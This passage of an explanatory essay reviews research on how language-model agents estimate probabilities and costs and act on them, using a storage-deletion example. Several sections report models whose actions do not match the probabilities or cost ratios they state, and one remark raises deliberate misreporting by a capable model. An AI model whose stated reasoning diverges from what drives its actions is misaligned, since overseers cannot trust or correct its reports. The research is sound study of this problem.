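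Ratings are quick, which is one reason people keep using them. Julian Talbot (2018) says matrices can be very effective for getting timely results in a workshop. Answering separate questions takes more work. Koscinski and colleagues relied on a team with two years' experience of rating vulnerabilities to apply SSVC to their 600 flaws. According to *BOD 26-04*, CISA reduces that work by publishing answers to three of the directive's four questions for every listed flaw, so each agency only has to determine whether its own system is exposed. Simple totals of consistent ratings can also beat people's overall impressions, as Dawes found. But Wolters Kluwer argues that time spent debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent working out how an accident could happen and whether the controls against it are reliable.

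An agent that already has a probability of 2% gains nothing by converting it to "medium". Its owner may still find it easier to give a range of 500 to 5,000 points for a loss than an exact figure. The agent can calculate with both ends of her range, which gives immediate deletion a score between 88 and −2. If the only alternative is to leave the volume alone, her range is too wide to settle the choice, and the agent should ask her to narrow it.

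## Whether language models keep the quantities apart

An owner can narrow her own range for a loss, but many of an agent's other figures come from a language model. If someone asks a model for the chance that a volume is in use and for the size of the loss, both answers may reflect one general impression that deletion is a bad idea. Suppose the answers are 5% and 6,000 points when the evidence supports 2% and 4,000. Deletion then scores −205 instead of 18. Correcting the loss would leave the probability wrong, as with the agent that raised its estimate "to be safe".

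Most tests of whether models keep their estimates apart have looked at probability and cost, because researchers can easily change one and keep the other fixed.

### Changing the stakes but not the evidence

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models, three sizes of Gemma 4 (up to 12 billion parameters) and three of Qwen3.5 (up to 9 billion). It used 200 short case descriptions written from 20 public datasets in areas such as finance, medicine, education and equipment failure. In one case, a student has passed none of nine courses. Offering support to a student who would have stayed anyway has a cost of 100, and failing to support one who drops out has a cost of 1,000. The usual threshold rule says the model should offer support if the probability of dropping out is at least 0.091.

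For each case, the researchers first asked the model for the probability alone, five times, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same evidence and a decision to make, and asked for both a probability and an action. They used five pairs of costs and eight ways of presenting them, including as insurance, a bet and a trade.

A model fails this test if its stated probability changes when the evidence hasn't, or if its action contradicts the probability it has just stated. When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted their stated probability. A model that chose at random would contradict itself half the time. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

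Mentioning costs also changed the probabilities. Some change is expected by chance, because a model's answers vary from one reply to the next, so Yamin and colleagues measured this variation and removed it:

excess change = √(average change² − change expected by chance²)

For example, if the stated probability changed by 0.20 on average and chance alone would produce a change of 0.12, the excess would be 0.16. The actual excess was between 0.16 and 0.24, depending on the model. In the storage example, a change of 0.16 could raise the stated chance that the volume is in use from 2% to 18%, and the agent would then wrongly ask the owner instead of making a copy. But the average covers many cases with less extreme probabilities and counts changes in both directions, so it doesn't show whether models exaggerate a danger when more is at stake.

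Written reasoning helped the better models act on their own estimates. When prompted to work through the problem, Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models contradicted their estimates in only 5% to 8% of decisions. The other three models still did so in 15% to 50% of decisions, even with reasoning or a worked example.

### What training fixed

Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on examples of correct behaviour. Each example paired the probability the model had given before it saw any costs with the action that followed from that probability. The training therefore taught models to act consistently with their own estimates, even when those estimates were badly wrong.

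Training on short answers reduced the excess change in probability to between 0.02 and 0.12. It also reduced contradictions for every model. This improvement was almost as large on subjects left out of the training, but smaller with new ways of presenting the costs. When training left out a whole family of presentations, such as both betting and trading, contradictions still occurred in 16% to 43% of decisions.

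Training on written calculations produced the most consistent decisions on familiar layouts, with errors below 2% for the three better models. But on unfamiliar layouts, Gemma E4B and the two larger Qwen models did worse than they had before training, when the prompt simply asked them to reason. They may have learned to calculate from the layouts they had seen without learning to recognise the same costs in a new one.

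An operator can avoid part of this problem without training the model by asking it only for a probability and leaving the costs to ordinary code, as the robot controller CATWAY does. This doesn't help when the costs appear only in an email or a contract, because a model still has to find them and notice if one is missing.

### Noticing that a cost is missing

To test this last ability, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs in half of the decisions with irrelevant sentences of similar length, such as one giving the number of minutes the intervention takes. The models had to identify which costs, if any, were missing, and to choose an action only if they had both.

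Without training or written reasoning, the models gave the right answer in 11% to 43% of cases. A model that always answered "nothing is missing" would have scored 50%, because half of the cases were complete. Asking for reasoning or providing a worked example helped the larger models, but none scored above 87%.

Training improved this considerably, but a single model that had learned to check for missing costs made worse decisions when all the costs were given. The researchers therefore also built a two-stage system. One trained model checks whether any costs are missing. If none are, it passes the case to a second model trained only on decisions with complete costs.

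| System | Correctly identified what was missing | Contradicted its own probability in complete cases | Everything correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, trained on short answers | 85% to 99.7% | 12% to 27% | 78% to 94% |
| One model, trained on written reasoning | 59% to 93% | 9% to 50% | Lower than with short answers, for every model |
| Two-stage system | 85% to 99.7% | 2% to 18% | 88% to 99% for five of the six models |

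For the smallest Gemma model, the two-stage system was within two points of a single model trained on short answers. This supports separating the check for missing inputs from the decision, at least in small models. A storage agent that hasn't been told what the data is worth should report this and ask, because there is no threshold for deletion without that figure.

### Larger models

These failures mostly concern small models that answer immediately. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested larger ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several Gemini models. They gave each model a table of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features. They had generated the tables themselves, so they knew the correct probability for a new case. They asked the model for that probability in one conversation and for decisions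 about the new case at nine cost thresholds in others.

They divided the loss from each decision into two parts:

total loss = belief loss + optimisation residual

Belief loss is what a model would lose by acting on its stated probability when the correct one is different. The optimisation residual is what the model loses or gains by not acting on its stated probability. Suppose the true chance that the storage volume is in use is 4%, and the model can only delete it or leave it alone. Deletion scores −64, so the model should leave the volume alone.

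| Agent's estimate | Action | Belief loss | Residual | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Delete | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| 4% | Delete | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 2% | Leave alone | 64 | −64 | 0 |

The first agent needs better evidence and the second needs a better decision rule. The third chooses correctly because its two mistakes cancel out, so its owner would notice a problem only after correcting one of them.

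On the simplest tables, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors when they could reason before answering. The next table shows results on harder tables, as a share of the largest possible loss.

| Model and reasoning setting | Belief loss, three features | Residual, three features | Belief loss, five features | Residual, five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.005 |
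| GPT-5.5, none | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, none | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, high | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, minimal | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, none | 0.017 | 0.131 | 0.031 | 0.061 |

Most of the remaining loss came from errors in the probability estimates when reasoning was on. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 and Gemini Flash Lite estimated probabilities about as well but often chose the wrong action. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well with or without reasoning.

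Some of the belief loss may not come from mistakes. Sun and colleagues calculated the correct answer by assuming that only the number of "yes" features mattered, which the prompt didn't say. When they instead calculated it from the outcomes of past cases with exactly the same features, the average loss fell by 18% on the three-feature tables and 25% on the five-feature tables.

GPT-5.5 with medium reasoning stated a probability in one conversation and chose an action in another, and the action matched the probability 98.4% of the time. When the researchers supplied the probability and removed the evidence, this rose to 100%. Without reasoning, the figures were 87.0% and 87.7%, so the model chose wrongly about one time in eight even when given the probability. An agent run without reasoning to save money may therefore fail to apply a simple rule reliably.

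The results are encouraging for large models that reason, but the problems were artificial and stated every cost clearly. The models also gave their probabilities without being told any costs, so the experiment didn't directly test whether costs would have changed those probabilities.

### Training one quantity at a time

Sun and colleagues also trained two models with 8 billion parameters by rewarding them for accurate probabilities, good decisions or both. In one task, the model read a weather report, estimated the chance of serious hail and decided whether to issue a warning. The table shows how training changed Qwen3-8B's losses when it gave probabilities and decisions in separate conversations. Negative numbers are improvements.

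| What the training rewarded | Total loss | Belief loss | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate probabilities | −0.024 | −0.125 | +0.101 |
| Good decisions | −0.184 | −0.020 | −0.165 |
| Each, in separate examples | −0.159 | −0.136 | −0.023 |
| An accurate probability, then an action that matches it | −0.008 | −0.136 | +0.128 |

Rewarding accurate probabilities made the probabilities much better but hardly improved the decisions. Rewarding good decisions had the opposite effect, so the model apparently learned to choose well without relying on the probability it reported. That probability would therefore be of little use to an owner checking a decision.

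The last method worked well only when the model could see its earlier estimate while deciding. It then reduced the total loss by 0.122. A designer who uses this method should keep the estimate in the conversation until the agent acts.

### Stated costs and the costs behind choices

All these tests gave the models the costs. An owner who hasn't specified any might ask the agent what costs it is using. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether such answers match what models do. It tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama-4 Scout and GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning) on four kinds of medical diagnosis. The models could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer the decision.

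Since choices alone don't reveal both probabilities and costs, the researchers asked for each probability separately. They then looked for the costs that best explained the choices, assuming that a model usually picks the action with the lowest expected cost but sometimes departs from it:

chance of choosing action a = exp(−expected cost of a) / sum of exp(−expected cost) over all three actions

This gives the costs of a missed illness and of deferring, each relative to the cost of a false alarm. The researchers also asked the models to state these ratios, in general and for particular patients. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the relevant probability, predicted the model's decision.

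| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the case | Costs inferred from choices | Costs inferred after the prompt supplied the model's own probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

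The models often exaggerated how much worse they considered a missed illness than a false alarm. Similarly, a storage agent might tell its owner that it considers lost data a hundred times as bad as wasted space, but delete volumes as if lost data were only ten times as bad.

The comparison somewhat favours the inferred costs, because the researchers fitted those costs to the same decisions they tested them on. Some models also deferred in almost every case, which any set of costs that gives deferring a low cost will predict. For Llama, the inferred costs predicted decisions barely better than the costs it stated for each case. But the stated costs of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning predicted only about a quarter of its decisions, too few for those costs to be a useful explanation of what it did.

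The last column shows a different problem. When the prompt included a probability, even the model's own estimate, the models deferred less often, as if the penalty for deferring had increased. The evidence and the available actions were the same.

Yamin and colleagues tested how much this matters by predicting how much each model would benefit from being given the correct probabilities. When they assumed that the model's costs would stay the same, their predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual benefits, so the models predicted to benefit more tended to benefit slightly less. When they used the costs inferred from the new decisions, the correlation was 0.75.

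This weakens one of the main arguments for separate estimates, that people can correct one figure without changing the others. If an audit shows that 3% of old volumes are in use and the owner puts that figure in the prompt, the agent may also become less willing to ask her questions. Leaving the costs to ordinary code also avoids this problem.

Telling a model which costs to use usually moved the inferred costs towards the requested ones, but some stopped short and others went too far. They moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. An owner who writes "a wrongful deletion is 40 times as bad as a wasted volume" in a prompt therefore can't assume that the agent uses that ratio without checking its decisions.

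### Whether the stated probability contains what the model knows

Inferring costs in this way assumes that the model acts on the probability it reports. Yamin, Tang and colleagues had already tested that assumption on the same four models in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). They asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations and compared both with the patients' actual conditions.

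Their main test doesn't require knowing the model's costs. Suppose a storage agent reports a 2% chance that each of a hundred volumes is in use, then deletes half and keeps the rest. If the volumes it keeps turn out to be in use more often than the ones it deletes, its choices reflected information missing from its stated probability. If that probability had contained everything the agent knew, it could still have chosen differently from one volume to the next, but those differences wouldn't help predict which volumes were in use.

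All four models failed this test on all four kinds of diagnosis, but by different amounts. Knowing the model's decision as well as its probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15% for Llama. The researchers consider the reduction relatively small for the strongest models.

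They also checked whether choices shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations of model and diagnosis, and only Llama's decisions about fever clearly broke the pattern. Passing both tests would show that a model behaves like someone who holds the stated belief, but it wouldn't rule out deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently capable model.

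In *Knowing what you know is not enough* (2025), Pal and colleagues tested whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs. According to Sun and colleagues, the paper found that models with well-calibrated probabilities didn't necessarily act consistently with those probabilities.

### Caution or a lower estimate

An agent that turns down a good bet may dislike risk, or it may be acting on a lower probability than the one it reports. This distinction matters in an experiment by Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), described in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* They offered models a series of nine programming jobs that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure. Before each job, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them.

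A model maximizing average profit would accept any job with more than a 50% chance of success. Each model's decisions mostly followed a threshold, as a rational agent's would, and the thresholds implied that every model was risk-averse. But the models were also overconfident, so they often accepted jobs they then failed.

Some models learned from their failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut the share of jobs it accepted to about half and made more money, although its stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its choices, and its average profit stayed near zero.

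Barkan and colleagues take Sonnet's behaviour as a sign of strong risk aversion, but the model may instead have kept reporting high probabilities while acting on lower ones. If it declines after reporting a 70% chance of success, which implies an average profit of 40 cents, it may be avoiding the risk of losing a dollar, or it may have learned that it succeeds only half the time when it says 70%. An owner would change the agent's attitude to risk in the first case and its estimates in the second.

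The prompt may also have produced some of the caution, because it told the models to decline jobs when they weren't confident. The models gave the probability and the decision in the same reply, so they could have made one fit the other. The agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than the results of the tests that used separate conversations. The researchers also turned off hidden reasoning, to get estimates before the models attempted the work.

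In another experiment, ten models tried to fix faults in real software, and the researchers asked them to estimate their chance of success after every step. All the models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. The models that used reasoning did no better than the others. An agent could similarly become more confident that it has identified an unused volume during a long search that finds little new evidence.

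### Ratings that follow one impression

When someone rates several qualities at once, an overall impression can influence every rating, which psychologists call the halo effect. If an agent rated the storage deletion on all seven quantities in one reply, it might call the loss small, the volume probably unused and the action easy to reverse just because deletion looked like a sensible way to finish the task. An owner would then take the ratings as seven separate reasons to delete, although they all came from that one impression.

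Ratings can also agree for good reasons, as when a volume's name suggests both that it is in use and that losing it would do serious harm. A test for halo has to remove the agreement that the facts explain. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) did this for essay marking. Twelve models marked 977 Portuguese essays on five skills, and most of the models also marked 1,400 English essays. The study estimated how good each essay was and how strict each model was, then measured how strongly a model's five marks were correlated after accounting for both.

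The first comparison with people suggested that the models showed at least as much halo as trained human markers, but it used different essays and marking scales for the two groups. When Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same scales, no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two human markers. The study therefore found no good evidence that models show more halo than people, which is only mildly reassuring because the human marks showed halo too.

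Asking for each mark in a separate call halved the halo effect. Sunkavalli added this test after registering the study plan, so it needs repeating, but an operator could easily try separate calls. Making seven calls instead of one is probably worthwhile for a deletion that could lose 4,000 points and wasteful for tidying a log folder. The marks may still reflect a shared impression if each call includes the same persuasive description of the task.

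The models also differed in how strict they were. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the average marks of the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart, although all the models agreed with the human marks to a similar extent. Switching to another version of the same model changed its marks by up to 133 points. Asking a model more than once and averaging its answers made the marks more stable but not more accurate.

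If ratings of actions behave this way, a hard limit on a model's rating could become stricter or looser whenever the provider updates the model. For example, an agent might block any action that the model rates below 80 out of 100 for reversibility. If a new version rated everything 13 points higher, an action that used to get 70 would pass, even though it was no easier to undo. Sunkavalli found that marking the same 20 essays again after each update detected four of five such shifts. An operator could similarly re-rate a fixed set of actions whose effects are known.
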